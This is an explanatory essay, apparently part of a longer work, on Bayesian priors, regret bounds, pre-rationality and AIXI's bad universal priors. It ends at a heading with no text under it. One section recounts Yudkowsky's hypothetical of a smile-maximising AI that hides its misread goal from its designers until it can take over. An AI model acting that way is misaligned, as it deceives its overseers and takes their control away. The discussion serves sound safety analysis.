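Suppose there are N experts and T rounds, and that each expert loses between 0 and 1 points in every round. The weighted-experts algorithm works as follows:

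- Give every expert the same starting weight.
- In each round, pick an expert at random, with probabilities in proportion to the weights, and follow its advice.
- When the result comes in, multiply each expert's weight by e^(−η × its loss), where η is a small number fixed in advance.

An expert that does badly soon has little influence, though its weight never reaches zero. The algorithm's expected regret, compared with the best single expert, is at most

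(ln N)/η + ηT/8

The first part is the cost of starting without knowing which expert is best, and the second is the cost of reacting to results that may be luck. A larger η makes the first part smaller and the second larger. The best compromise makes them equal, and the total is then

√((T/2) × ln N)

With 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.074, so one completely wrong prediction reduces an expert's weight by about 7%. The two terms in the limit on regret are about 93 each, so the limit is about 186, or less than 0.02 per round. A billion experts would raise it only to about 322, because the limit depends on the logarithm of the number of experts.

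The proof makes no assumption about how events come about. It holds even if an opponent who knows the weights chooses each round's losses to hurt the algorithm, as long as the opponent can't predict the algorithm's random picks.

If one of the 1,000 experts always predicts that the last outcome will repeat, it makes at most 14 mistakes in 10,000 tosses of the coin with the doubling runs, so the algorithm makes at most about 200 on average. The agent that assumed a fixed bias would make more than 4,000. The algorithm does better partly because it has a better list of hypotheses, and a Bayesian could add the same rule to its list. But if the Bayesian's hypothesis were that the rule is always right, the rule's first mistake would reduce that hypothesis's probability to zero, while the algorithm can use a rule even if everyone knows it is false.

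Steinhardt's *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics* (2014) makes guarantees of this kind a central part of its case against relying on Bayesian methods. In one example, you bet on horse races and can see other people's bets before making your own. After a fairly small number of races, you can do almost as well as the best of them, even if there are a billion people and their results are related in complicated ways.

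Steinhardt also thought the method's assumptions were easier to examine. The user has to assume that at least one expert on the list will do well, and then knows how much worse the algorithm could do than that expert. A Bayesian method has the best average performance if the prior generated the data. Steinhardt pointed out that the prior rarely does, and that Bayesian methods often work anyway, so they must depend on some other assumption that nobody has stated.

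### How starting weights bring back a prior

The guarantee above requires giving all experts equal starting weights, which is impossible if the list is infinite. It may also be unwise for a finite list if some experts are much more promising than others. Unequal starting weights behave very much like a prior.

This is easiest to see if the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened, the penalty from the maximum-entropy argument. Suppose each expert announces probabilities, and the agent announces their weighted average. If the weights add up to 1, the dominance argument for the universal prior also applies to an expert with starting weight w:

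agent's total loss ≤ expert's total loss + ln(1/w)

With 1,000 equal experts, the extra loss is at most 6.9. For an expert with a starting weight of one in a billion, it is at most 20.7, and for one with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, it is at most 693. Bayesian updating with the starting weights as the prior achieves these bounds.

Steinhardt used this connection to answer people who were Bayesians because they wanted to use Solomonoff induction. We can treat every computer program as an expert and penalize complicated ones more. This method will eventually do about as well as any of the programs, even if none of them produced the data. Steinhardt noted that for this measure of loss the method is "just normal Bayesian updating", while other measures lead to different methods.

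A Bayesian uses the weight w to express how probable a hypothesis is. In the experts algorithm, w sets how much extra loss to accept before catching up with an expert, and nobody has to believe that any expert is right. The total weight is limited, so a designer who wants the AI to catch up quickly with one expert must let it take longer with others. As with the choice of universal machine, the choice of weights matters most for the AI's early decisions.

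The same ideas led to a partial answer to Soares and Fallenstein's question about uncertainty in mathematics. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published logical induction, a method for giving probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. It treats the probabilities as prices in a market where the traders are all the strategies a computer can run reasonably quickly. The method sets prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. As a result, the price of every provable statement approaches 100%, and if no quick strategy can find a pattern in the far digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" settles near 10%. The method is far too slow to use, and its guarantees don't limit how long the prices take to become good. Its traders also need starting budgets, which play much the same role as experts'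 starting weights.

### Steinhardt and Yudkowsky on an AI that changes

Yudkowsky replied to Steinhardt in the comments with the example of a self-improving AI whose goal is to maximise smiles. At first it produces smiles by making people happy, so its record looks excellent. Once it is clever enough, it realises that its designers have misunderstood its goal and hides this from them. When it has the technology, it fills the universe with tiny smiley faces. Yudkowsky doubted that any guarantee based on the AI's past behaviour could deal with this.

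Steinhardt answered that this was a poor test of a statistical method, because any proposed solution would involve a lot of guesswork, but sketched one anyway. The AI could use the experts method with an added action, "ask the programmers", which would always carry a small penalty, say 0.001 points. It would ask whenever it was more than trivially uncertain, and would act more independently as it learned. Yudkowsky proposed something similar, a Bayesian AI that would be uncertain about its goal and ask its programmers when the difference mattered.

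Steinhardt also doubted that a capable agent would have this problem, because an agent as intelligent as a person should cope with a change of context. Another commenter pointed out that changes of context often confuse people. In any case, the AI in the example has understood the new situation, but the people relying on its record have not.

Yudkowsky's objection identifies a limitation of regret bounds. Suppose all the experts that advise us to trust the AI have been right for 10,000 rounds. The bound allows the algorithm to follow them in the next round, when they are all wrong, because it counts one round as a loss of at most 1 point. If the worst round could do as much harm as a million ordinary ones, we would have to multiply the limit of 186 by a million, and the guarantee would be true but useless.

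However, a Bayesian guarantee has the same weakness. Steinhardt pointed out that a program could fit everything we have seen and then severely punish our next decision, much like the program in which the sun stops rising. In Steinhardt's view, giving such a program a low prior doesn't solve the problem, and it distracts Bayesians from asking which assumptions would justify confidence. That seems right, but an agent has to handle the program somehow when it acts, and Steinhardt did not offer an alternative set of assumptions.

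### The Bayesian reply from Wald's theorem

Bayesians can argue that all these methods are implicitly Bayesian. Between the late 1930s and 1950, the statistician Abraham Wald studied rules for turning evidence into action. One rule dominates another if it does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. Wald proved in his complete class theorem that, under certain conditions, every undominated rule is the best for some prior, or a limit of such rules.

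In the medical example, an ill patient gained 8 points from treatment, after side effects, and a healthy patient lost 2. The test was right 90% of the time. The table gives the average result of each of the four simple rules.

| Rule | If the patient is ill | If the patient is healthy | Prior for illness at which it is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never treat | 0 | 0 | below 2.7% |
| Treat after a positive test | 7.2 | −0.2 | 2.7% to 69% |
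| Always treat | 8 | −2 | above 69% |
| Treat after a negative test | 0.8 | −1.8 | none |

Treating after a negative test is worse than treating after a positive one in both states, so it isn't best for any prior. Each of the other three rules is undominated and is best for some range of priors. A doctor who never thinks about priors but follows one of these three rules acts exactly like a Bayesian who has one of the priors in the last column.

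The simplest version of the theorem assumes that there are finitely many states, that losses are bounded, and that the agent can choose between rules at random. With infinitely many states, we may also need to include limits of Bayesian rules. For example, the average of measurements with normally distributed errors is the limit of Bayesian estimates under wider and wider priors, but it is not the best estimate under any proper prior.

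The theorem also applies to agents that keep a set of priors. An agent that allows every probability of illness from 0 to 1 and judges each rule by its worst case will never treat anyone, because every other rule can lose points. It therefore acts like a Bayesian who is more than 97.3% sure that the patient is healthy. In this case, using the worst-case rule still amounts to choosing a prior, and how we measured losses determined which one.

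Yudkowsky's view was close to the one Soares expressed with the Carnot engine. He had no objection to using any method that works, but thought there should be a Bayesian explanation of why it works. He also said that he understood the complete class theorem least of the arguments of this kind, and that it was probably not his main reason for being a Bayesian.

Steinhardt accepted the theorem but thought it was of little use. It implies that some Bayesian rule is at least as good as the one we have, but it doesn't identify that rule, and finding it might take unlimited computing power. An undominated rule can also be bad. "Never treat" is undominated, and so is the rule that suits the lottery player born 90% sure of winning. Steinhardt preferred a rule slightly worse than the best one to a terrible rule that was undominated.

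The theorem also compares rules only over a specified list of possible states. If the list omits the true state, as Kosoy expects it will for any AI in the real world, a rule can be undominated over the listed states and still do badly. When a problem has very many unknowns, as in the dispute between Robins and Wasserman and their critics, the prior that matches a good rule may be one that nobody would have chosen without first knowing the rule.

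Steinhardt thought a designer should often choose a rule for its guarantees first and then find out which prior it corresponds to. Suppose the designer wants to help ill patients as much as possible without making healthy ones worse off by more than 0.2 points on average. The designer should then treat only patients who test positive, and doesn't need to assume anything about how common the disease is. But this choice depends on the limit, because with a limit of 2 points the same reasoning would lead the designer to treat everyone. The theorem doesn't determine which limit is right.

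## Whether a Bayesian AI could judge or replace its own prior

Even if nobody ever finds a canonical prior, a Bayesian AI could still form beliefs, because a running Bayesian AI already has a prior. It would use that prior to answer every question, including questions about priors. The danger is that the prior could be bad and the AI would see no reason to change it.

### Why an agent expects its own prior to do best

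Suppose an AI gives rain tomorrow a probability of 70%, and we offer to change this to 50%. To decide whether the change would make it more accurate, the AI has to estimate how accurate each number will be, using its own 70% probability of rain.

We can measure accuracy with the log score, which is the logarithmic penalty from the maximum-entropy argument without its minus sign, so scores closer to zero are better. The AI expects these scores:

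- If it keeps 70%: 0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 = −0.611
- If it switches to 50%: 0.7 × ln 0.5 + 0.3 × ln 0.5 = −0.693

It therefore expects the change to worsen its forecast. The table gives the scores three agents with different beliefs would expect from each forecast.

| Agent's own probability of rain | Expected score from 50% | Expected score from 70% | Expected score from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
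| 50% | −0.693 | −0.780 | −1.204 |
| 70% | −0.693 | −0.611 | −0.765 |
| 90% | −0.693 | −0.441 | −0.325 |

Each agent expects to do best with its own number. In general, if P is the agent's own probability distribution and Q is any other, then

sum of P(x) × log P(x) ≥ sum of P(x) × log Q(x)

where the sums run over all possible outcomes x. The two sides are equal only if P and Q are the same. The proof uses the fact that log t is never greater than t − 1. The right side minus the left is the sum of P(x) × log(Q(x)/P(x)), which therefore can't be greater than the sum of Q(x) − P(x). Both distributions add up to 1, so that sum is at most zero.

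The same applies to actions. An agent picks the plan with the highest expected utility under its own prior, so it can't expect a plan chosen under another prior to do better. An AI that could rewrite its prior would normally keep it. It might change it if somebody paid it to, or if a simpler prior saved a lot of computing time, but it would not be correcting what it saw as a mistake.

The AI can still learn and defer to others. Suppose it gives rain a probability of 50% and knows that a forecaster is about to announce either 90% or 10%. If the AI thinks her forecasts are well calibrated, it expects a score of −0.325 from adopting whichever number she announces, so it will adopt that number. But it defers to her because her forecasts are good evidence under its prior. An AI whose prior implied that they were noise would ignore her, and would expect to be more accurate as a result. Similarly,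 whether people can correct an AI by arguing with it depends on how much weight its prior gives to what they say.

### Why a prior over priors does not help

A designer who can't decide between several priors might give the AI all of them, with a probability for each. The combination is itself a single prior, even though using it sounds more open-minded than choosing one of them.

For example, the two doctors put the probability of disease at 10% and 1% before a test. If an AI thinks each doctor is equally likely to have the right prior, its own probability of disease is the average, 5.5%. A positive test multiplies the odds by nine, which raises the AI's probability from 5.5% to about 34.4%.

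The AI gets the same answer if it keeps the two priors separate. A positive result had a probability of 18% under the first doctor's prior and 10.8% under the second's, so the AI's confidence in the first doctor rises from 50% to 62.5%. The doctors' posteriors are 50% and 8.3%, and weighting them by 62.5% and 37.5% gives 34.4%.

The mixture lets the AI shift its trust towards whichever prior predicts better, but somebody had to choose the equal weights. If the designer is unsure about those too, the AI can have a probability distribution over weights, which again averages out to one prior. However many levels the designer adds, the AI still reasons from a single set of starting probabilities, and the question of how to choose a prior now applies to the top level.

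A mixture also can't shift weight to a prior it doesn't include. Adding a "none of the above" hypothesis doesn't solve this, because Bayes' rule requires the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis, and "none of the above" doesn't imply one. The designer has to supply that probability, for example by assuming that all outcomes are equally likely if the other hypotheses are false, which makes the catch-all one more specific hypothesis.

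The AI also cannot conclude that its prior is wrong just because the evidence was improbable. Any particular sequence of 100 tosses of a fair coin has a probability of about one in 10³⁰, so a tiny probability is not unusual. Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses the AI has. If all of them predict badly, the one that predicts least badly will still gain probability.

### Dai's alien device

Wei Dai, who raised the idea that priors might be a matter of values, thought people could sometimes notice a mistake in a prior when a Bayesian AI could not. His example uses the halting problem, the task of determining whether a given computer program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly for every program.

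Dai (2005), in *is induction unformalizable?*, imagined that an advanced alien civilisation contacts Earth and offers to sell black boxes that solve the halting problem, answering one query an hour. The aliens say that physics permits things no computer can do. Scientists test a free sample in every way they can think of and find no mistakes. Many people want to buy a box. But the AI that protects Earth from interstellar fraud has a universal prior, which includes only worlds that a computer program can produce, so it gives the aliens' claim a probability of zero and attributes the box's perfect record to "pure chance".

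We could give the AI a prior based on a stronger kind of machine, one that can solve the halting problem for ordinary computers. But that machine can't solve the halting problem for machines like itself, so the aliens could return with a box that can. Dai had earlier proposed measuring an object's complexity by the length of its description in set theory, the standard language of mathematics, which covers far more than computer programs do. But no finite description in set theory can define a device that correctly determines whether each statement of set theory is true, so a prior built this way would also give such a device a probability of zero.

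Dai (2009) later generalised the argument in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*. He considered any fully specified prior and "the first object to which this prior gives a probability below some extremely small number". That phrase is a short description of the object, so a prior that favours everything with a short description should have given it a much higher probability, but by definition this one didn't.

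AI researcher Abram Demski asked whether the argument depended on measuring simplicity by description length. Dai answered with a version that uses only dominance, the property behind the universal prior's guarantees. He took a series of objects whose probabilities under the first prior shrink extremely fast, and defined a second prior under which they shrink much more slowly. The ratio of the first prior's probabilities to the second's then falls toward zero, so the first doesn't dominate the second. The same construction works for any definable prior, so no definable prior can dominate all the others.

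This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes a broader universal prior will turn out to be canonical, but it doesn't help us choose between the existing candidates. As a commenter under *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* pointed out, every system of description has this limit, so we have to stop somewhere and rule out some descriptions. Stopping at what computers can do may not be the best choice, but the argument doesn't identify a better one.

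In *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* (2010), Dai turned the example into a claim about minds. People started with no concept of probability, developed expected value, Bayesian updating and the universal prior, and then began to suspect that the last two were wrong or incomplete. A Bayesian AI with a universal prior could be highly intelligent, he wrote, and still "would not be able to realize that the prior is wrong". He thought this showed a defect in the AI, not just a difference of opinion, but he wasn't sure how to establish that.

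### What the AI would still get right

The fraud-prevention AI in the story gives up too easily. It can't believe that the box solves the halting problem for every program, but it will only see a finite number of answers. Any finite list of answers is the output of some computer program, so the universal prior gives a positive probability to everything the scientists could observe.

The AI also has hypotheses on which the box is reliable. One might be that its answers will agree with every check the scientists make. Suppose this takes 100 more bits to write than the hypothesis that the box answers at random, so it starts out 2¹⁰⁰ times less probable. If a random answer has a 50% chance of being right, each correct answer doubles the odds in favour of reliability. The two hypotheses are equally probable after 100 correct answers, and after 120 the AI favours reliability by about a million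 to one. At one query an hour, that takes five days. The AI could then recommend buying the boxes, while still thinking they must contain a very powerful but ordinary computer.

People could not easily show that the AI was mistaken. The commenters under *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* discussed an impostor box that classifies a program as stopping only if there is a proof of this below some enormous length. One commenter designed a test program that searches all proofs up to that length for a proof that it will stop. If it finds one, it runs forever, and otherwise it stops. Assuming that the proof system proves only true statements, the program can't find such a proof, so it stops. A genuine device will classify the program correctly, but the impostor won't.

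But the search would take far longer than the universe is likely to last, and an impostor that used a stronger proof system would pass the test. The people who believed the aliens would therefore go well beyond their evidence. Another commenter asked Dai whether he had any reason besides intuition to think that the people in the story were right and the universal prior was wrong.

Yudkowsky had made a related reply in the 2009 discussion. He said that Solomonoff's prior is meant to do at least as well as any computable way of predicting the universe, and doesn't have to assume that the universe itself is computable. If a human brain works by computable rules, the human's way of predicting the box is already in the mixture and will gain weight if it succeeds.

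This separates two guarantees that are easy to confuse. *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) describes one standard of universal reliability, which requires a predictor to converge on every computable sequence or, more generally, on every computable probability distribution. If the world isn't computable, meeting this standard guarantees nothing. The second guarantee, which comes from dominance, holds whatever the world is like. *Solomonoff induction still works if the universe is uncomputable* defends the universal prior with Yudkowsky's argument that what matters is whether our methods of reasoning are computable.

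Dai at first accepted that a computable human couldn't beat the universal prior at prediction, but then looked for exceptions. In one of his games, an opponent with unlimited powers chooses every bit to contradict the universal prior's prediction, as Putnam's sequence did for computable priors. An agent that guesses from this prior is wrong every time, while a simple rule such as "always guess 0" is right infinitely often. Yudkowsky answered that counting right and wrong guesses was the wrong test. The prior's probabilities would approach 50%, so its total log score would fall only a limited amount behind that of someone who always assigned 50% to each outcome.

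Dai then found a game without an opponent. It uses an endless string of 1s with an occasional 0, where the busy beaver numbers determine the gaps between the 0s. These numbers measure how much a simple machine with a given number of parts can do before it stops, and they grow faster than any sequence a computer can calculate. In each round, a player can take a guaranteed 1/2¹⁰⁰ of a point or bet that the next bit is a 0, which earns 1 point if the bet is right and nothing otherwise.

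Someone who understands the gaps will take the certain payment every time after the first few rounds, because the tiny payments will add up to far more than 1 point by the time the next 0 arrives. An agent with the universal prior has also seen the earlier gaps, but it keeps giving a little probability to simple continuations, such as a next gap exactly twice as long as the last. Whenever it reaches the point where such a continuation would put a 0, and the probability is above 1/2¹⁰⁰, it bets on a 0 and loses. This happens after every 0, so the agent's shortfall grows without limit.

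Critics objected that the human player starts out knowing what the sequence is. Dai agreed that explaining how anyone could come to believe this without being told is a deep problem. The stakes are also tiny, since each mistaken bet loses 1/2¹⁰⁰ of a point. But the example does counter Yudkowsky's argument in one respect. A person can sometimes prove that one action is better than another without being able to calculate the value of either, and the guarantee about predictions doesn't cover decisions made this way.

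In 2012 Dai asked a more cautious question in *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*: might an AI that approximated Solomonoff's method do as well as any other agent we could build, even if we didn't consider all its beliefs correct? For the alien boxes, the answer seems to be yes. The worry is greater for a real AI because, as Neth pointed out, any prior it could calculate would also rule out some ordinary computable sequences. Its blind spots could include things that people might actually encounter.

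Dai also wondered whether a Bayesian AI could escape its limits without changing its prior. If the AI came to trust one of the boxes and consulted it before acting, the two together might behave like a single agent with a prior that no computer could calculate. But the AI's original prior determines whether it would come to trust the box.

### Hanson's test for where a prior came from

So far the AI has judged its prior by how well it expects the prior to predict. It could also consider how it came to have that prior. If you learned that you were convinced fleas sing only because an experimenter had altered your brain, you would probably stop trusting that conviction, even without new evidence about fleas.

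Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, tried to turn this intuition into a rule. Economists usually model agents as if everyone's prior were common knowledge, which leaves no room for beliefs about how the priors arose. Hanson therefore imagined a "pre-agent" that doesn't yet know which prior it will receive. It has probabilities of its own, called a pre-prior, that cover both the world and the process that hands out priors. An agent is pre-rational if, for every prior p it might have received and every event E,

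pre-prior(E, given that my prior is p) = p(E)

An agent should treat the fact that it received a certain prior as information about the world, and that prior should be exactly what the pre-agent would believe after learning that fact.

This demanding condition means that your prior would have assigned an event a higher probability only in situations where the event really was more probable. Hanson gives the example of two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite. If each is pre-rational, neither can think that nature might just as easily have swapped their priors. Each must believe that their own prior is linked to the true size of the universe, and that the other's is linked to it only to the extent that it varies with their own.

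That is hard to believe about priors that come from genes. If there were a gene for optimism, you and your sister would each have inherited it or not by chance, and you wouldn't have been more likely to get it in a world where optimism was justified. Hanson concluded that people who accept the usual account of inheritance can't let their priors depend on such genetic differences. He also concluded that agents who agree closely enough about where their priors came from must have the same prior.

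Dai tested the condition on a robot. In the version that Demski gives in *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, a programmer tosses a coin to decide whether the robot will expect other coins to land heads with a probability of 2/3 or 1/3. Suppose the robot gets 2/3 and then learns about the programmer's toss. To be pre-rational about the next coin, it needs a pre-prior with both of these properties:

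- The probability of heads is 2/3, given that the programmer's toss produced the 2/3 prior.
- The probability of heads is 1/3, given that the programmer's toss produced the 1/3 prior.

But the programmer's toss has no effect on the next coin, so the probability of heads has to be the same in both cases. The robot could satisfy the condition only by believing that the two coins are connected, and it has good reason to think they aren't.

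The robot is still a good Bayesian. Its probabilities add up, it updates correctly, and nobody can sell it a set of bets on which it is certain to lose. It can say that heads has a probability of 2/3, and that if the programmer's coin had landed the other way, it would have had a mistaken prior. It expects a log score of −0.637 from using 2/3 and −0.693 from using 50%, so it expects no gain from switching. If the next coin is in fact fair, the expected score from using 2/3 is −0.752.

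Repeated tosses could correct the robot if its prior allowed for coins with different biases, but they wouldn't help if the programmer had instead used a random number to set how optimistic the robot was about everything it couldn't test.

### What the robot should do about it

Dai thought the robot example showed that pre-rationality makes sense only for agents with a rational maker. Hanson replied that pre-rationality had little to do with whether the maker was rational, and that the point was to take account of the information in how an agent was made.

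*Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* suggests that they were talking past each other. Demski takes Hanson to mean that once we learn which parts of our prior came from chance, we should remove their influence, for example by moving towards the average for our species. We would then be pre-rational, because we would regard whatever had shaped the rest of our beliefs as a good guide to the truth. On this reading, Hanson wasn't claiming that genes or programmers choose priors rationally.

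Demski agreed with Hanson that something is wrong with the robot's position, even though it breaks no law of probability. But he also agreed with Dai's main complaint, that Hanson's paper doesn't explain how an agent that fails the condition should change.

A designer who foresees the problem can build in a way to handle it. Demski gives the example of a robot whose memory is sometimes altered by cosmic rays. Its designer can set its probabilities so that, when it finds evidence that a ray has hit a memory cell, it distrusts and repairs the belief stored there. We could treat the coin-tossing programmer similarly. Suppose the robot's prior gives heads a probability of 2/3 if the programmer chose that number after careful measurement, and 1/2 if the programmer chose it at random. If the robot is 90% sure that the programmer was careful, it starts with a 65% probability of heads. When it learns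 about the coin toss, it moves to 50% by ordinary updating.

This works well, but only because the designer built the possibility of a careless programmer and a fallback value of 1/2 into the robot's prior. Hanson's condition doesn't determine either choice.

Dai suggested another way out, which relies on the symmetry between the two robots the programmer might have made. Each could reason that if it moved to 50%, the other would have done the same in its place. The robot with the 2/3 prior expects to score −0.637 and thinks the other robot would have scored −0.868. The average is −0.752, so if it cares equally about accuracy in both cases, it should prefer that both move to 50% and score −0.693. But this requires the robot to care about a case it knows didn't happen, as Dai's updateless agents do. The method also gives no obvious answer if the programmer was choosing between, say, 2/3 and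 90%.

Averaging the possible priors can reduce error, but it can't remove a mistake that all the priors share. In the discussion under *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, a critic imagined that everyone's initial probability for some claim came from rolling a die and dividing the result by ten. The average would be 35%, but the critic saw no reason to think this was any better than the number a person had rolled. Demski replied that averaging removes random variation without adding bias. In this example, it lowers the expected squared error whether the claim is true or false, but only by about 0.029. If the claim is true, the squared error is still about 0.42.

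Failing the condition doesn't always mean that a prior is bad, either. Suppose a lottery prize is a kit for building an AI. Riana, who understands probability, wins it and builds an AI that correctly gives each lottery ticket a one in 1,000 chance of winning. If the superstitious Sally had won, she would have built an AI that gave her own next ticket a one in ten chance. Riana's AI knows this and sensibly thinks that Sally's AI would have been wrong. But to be pre-rational, it would have to believe that Sally's ticket has a better chance if Sally builds the AI.

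Hanson accepted that people who think a crazy programmer would have given them crazy beliefs are not pre-rational by his definition. His main aim was to show that sane people who all know they are sane can't excuse their disagreements by saying they have different priors. Pre-rationality is therefore more useful to a designer as a warning than as a test. It can draw attention to a part of the prior that came from chance, but somebody still has to judge whether that part is a mistake and what should replace it.

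Dai also asked why the argument should apply only to priors. Our values depend on accidents of birth too, so by the same reasoning perhaps we should all adopt the values that a pre-agent would have chosen. He thought this was absurd enough to count against pre-rationality. Hanson answered that beliefs are about the world, while values are about the person who has them. This distinction is natural, but applying it requires separating an agent's prior from its values, which we can't do from its choices alone.

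Under the same post, Hanson defended the lack of instructions in his paper. He thought it was too much to ask for a complete method of becoming rational from any starting point, and that people should collect requirements for rationality one at a time. Demski replied that Dai had asked for something narrower, since the robot already met all the usual requirements. He compared Hanson's idea to the Nash equilibrium in game theory, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. When John Nash first proposed it, he didn't have to explain how players would reach one. But later researchers found that reaching one is often very hard, which gave them a reason to prefer less demanding concepts. Demski thought that if nobody can explain how an agent could become pre-rational, that will eventually count against the condition.

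### Irreversible decisions that rest on unsettled philosophy

Riana, Sally and the programmer all make choices that their AIs have little reason to revisit. The same could happen with an AI that sincerely wants to help people. *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* begins by suggesting that to create a Friendly AI, people may have to solve most of the open problems in philosophy within decades, or understand philosophy well enough to program an AI to solve them. Dai was not optimistic about either, but thought the second might be slightly easier.

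He was puzzled that people can do philosophy at all, because our ancestors had little use for it. Perhaps nearly every kind of mind can do it, and Bayesian agents with fixed priors are a strange exception. In that case, a capable AI of some other design might notice a bad prior much as people do. But the ability might instead be luck, or a side effect of something else that evolution selected for. An AI could then be far better than people at science and engineering but unable to see what was wrong with its basic assumptions.

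Training and testing can't easily settle this. We can check an AI's engineering by seeing whether a bridge it designed stands up, but there is no similar check on how much weight it should give to the possibility that it is in a simulation. An AI that trusts its principles because they have always worked still needs a standard for what counts as working, and it has to assume that past success is a guide to an unfamiliar kind of question. Two AIs with the same goals and the same evidence could differ on both the standard and the assumption, and still disagree after thinking carefully for a long time. Neither would necessarily reach the views that people would after thinking for as long.

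This would matter less if the AIs could always change course later. A cautious AI could put off any irreversible decision in an unfamiliar area until it was wiser, but it would need some idea of what being wiser means. Suppose it binds itself to do whatever a wiser version of itself would have wanted, and defines that version as one with more time to think but the same hypotheses and the same rules for setting priors. If it later decides that Bayesian probabilities were the wrong way to represent its beliefs, it will still be bound by a commitment that assumes they were right. Competition with other AIs might also push it to make such commitments before it had thought them through.

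People could try to avoid the problem by leaving the philosophy to their AIs, but the first AIs they trusted with it would shape the views of later ones. Designers would therefore need some confidence in the first AIs' starting attitudes. Good behaviour and excellent results on tasks that people can check would be only weak evidence of how an AI would reason where nobody can check the answer.

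## Whether an agent that acts can recover from a bad prior

An agent that only makes predictions sees the same evidence whatever it believes. If it expects rain and the day is dry, it finds out. An agent that acts chooses part of its own evidence, because it learns what follows the actions it takes but not what would have followed the others. A bad prior can therefore lead it to avoid the actions that would show the prior is wrong. The results on merging of opinions don't rule this out, because they assume that the agents receive the same evidence.

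Even an agent with a sensible prior can stop learning. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example that can be pictured as two buttons. Button A always gives a reward of 0.5. Button B gives nothing until some unknown step, then 1 at every step from then on. The agent thinks there is a 1/2 chance that B never gives a reward, a 1/4 chance that it does from the start, and a 1/4 chance that it starts later. The agent values reward at each step 90% as much as reward at the step before.

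Always pressing A is worth 0.5 a step on average. If the agent tries B once at the start, it has a 1/4 chance of earning 1 a step forever. Otherwise it loses the first step's reward, which leaves 0.45. The expected value is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.45, or about 0.59, so trying B is worthwhile. But if the agent tries B at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes about 99% sure that B will never give a reward, and another try is worth at most 0.46. If B starts giving rewards at step 101, the agent will keep pressing A and earn half of what it could have. An observer who could see B's rewards would notice the change immediately.

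### How AIXI chooses its actions

The best-known model of an ideal acting agent is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. An environment is a program that takes the agent's actions as input and returns the observations and rewards, perhaps with some randomness. AIXI gives every such environment ν a positive weight w(ν), with shorter programs getting more, and predicts by taking the weighted average:

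ξ(what the agent sees, given its actions) = the sum of w(ν) × ν(what the agent sees, given its actions) over all environments ν

AIXI then follows the policy with the highest expected reward under ξ. Later rewards count for less, and we can scale the total so that a policy worth 0.2 earns an average of 0.2 a step. When AIXI compares policies, it takes into account what it would learn from each, so it will try something unfamiliar if it expects the information to bring more reward than it gives up by trying. No computer can run AIXI, because none can calculate the universal prior.

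*From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent has a higher expected reward under AIXI's own prior, though others may do better in particular environments. This would be a strong reason to favor AIXI if the choice of universal machine hardly affected its behavior. The invariance theorem limits how much an odd choice of machine can harm prediction, but Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI has no such protection.

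### The indifference prior and the dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter's first bad prior makes AIXI indifferent between all its options. Suppose AIXI cares only about its first m steps and has two actions, 0 and 1. Leike and Hutter define a universal machine that treats the first m bits of every program as a secret key. If the key's bit for a step is 1, the machine flips the agent's action at that step before passing it to the environment.

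A universal prior treats the bits of a program like coin tosses. AIXI therefore gives even odds to the machine swapping each action, so the environment in effect receives a random action whatever AIXI does. Learning one bit of the key doesn't help AIXI predict the next. Every policy has the same expected reward, so AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. This machine is clearly contrived. It has no program of m bits or fewer, and the result fails if AIXI lives longer than the machine's designer planned for.

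The second bad prior, which they call the dogmatic prior, is more worrying because it works for agents with unlimited lives. Take any policy π that a computer could follow. Leike and Hutter define an environment, which we can call Hell, that behaves exactly as the ordinary universal prior ξ predicts for as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever does anything else, Hell pays nothing for ever. They then mix the two:

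new prior = 1/2 × Hell + ε/2 × ξ

Here ε is a small positive number. The mixture is still a universal prior because it gives every environment some weight. Hell has probability 1/(1 + ε) after rescaling, and the ordinary prior has ε/(1 + ε). Departing from π earns nothing in Hell and at most 1 otherwise, so its expected reward is less than ε. The theorem is that AIXI will keep following π as long as it expects π to earn more than ε.

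Wei Dai invented an example of this in which the agent just keeps printing "I am stupid". Suppose printing this earns 0.2 a step and ε is 0.001, which gives Hell a probability of about 0.999.

| What the agent does | Value in Hell (probability 0.999) | Value otherwise (probability 0.001) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps printing "I am stupid" | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Does anything else | 0 | at most 1 | at most 0.001 |

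The agent obeys, so it learns nothing about Hell. While it prints the sentence, Hell and the ordinary prior assign the same probability to everything it sees, so after a million steps the odds are still 999 to 1. An onlooker with the same prior could easily recover from it. If the onlooker saw another agent print something different and then receive any reward, the probability of Hell would fall to zero.

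A bias of 999 to 1, or about 10 bits of program length, would raise the upper bound on a predictor's total error by at most 3.5. But if Dai's agent could in fact earn 1 a step by printing something else, the same bias would make it miss out on 0.8 at every step forever. Any odds above 4 to 1, or two bits, would do the same, because the agent would then expect less from printing something else than the 0.2 a step it already earns.

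Dai thought that people might eventually train the agent out of its habit by withholding rewards, because the agent has little to lose once it expects less than ε from obeying. But if ε is small enough, it may be impossible to withhold rewards consistently. A cosmic ray that occasionally triggered a reward could be enough to keep the agent obedient.

A designer who picked an ordinary programming language would probably not get a dogmatic prior by accident, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this. The usual test for a natural machine, whether it has a short interpreter on a reference machine, doesn't exclude such priors. Leike and Hutter calculate that the interpreter for a dogmatic machine needs little more than the ordinary machine, the policy π and the number ε. The policy can be very short, such as "always print the same sentence". Conversely, running ordinary programs on the dogmatic machine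 takes about 10 extra bits when ε is 0.001.

### What remains of the claim that AIXI is optimal

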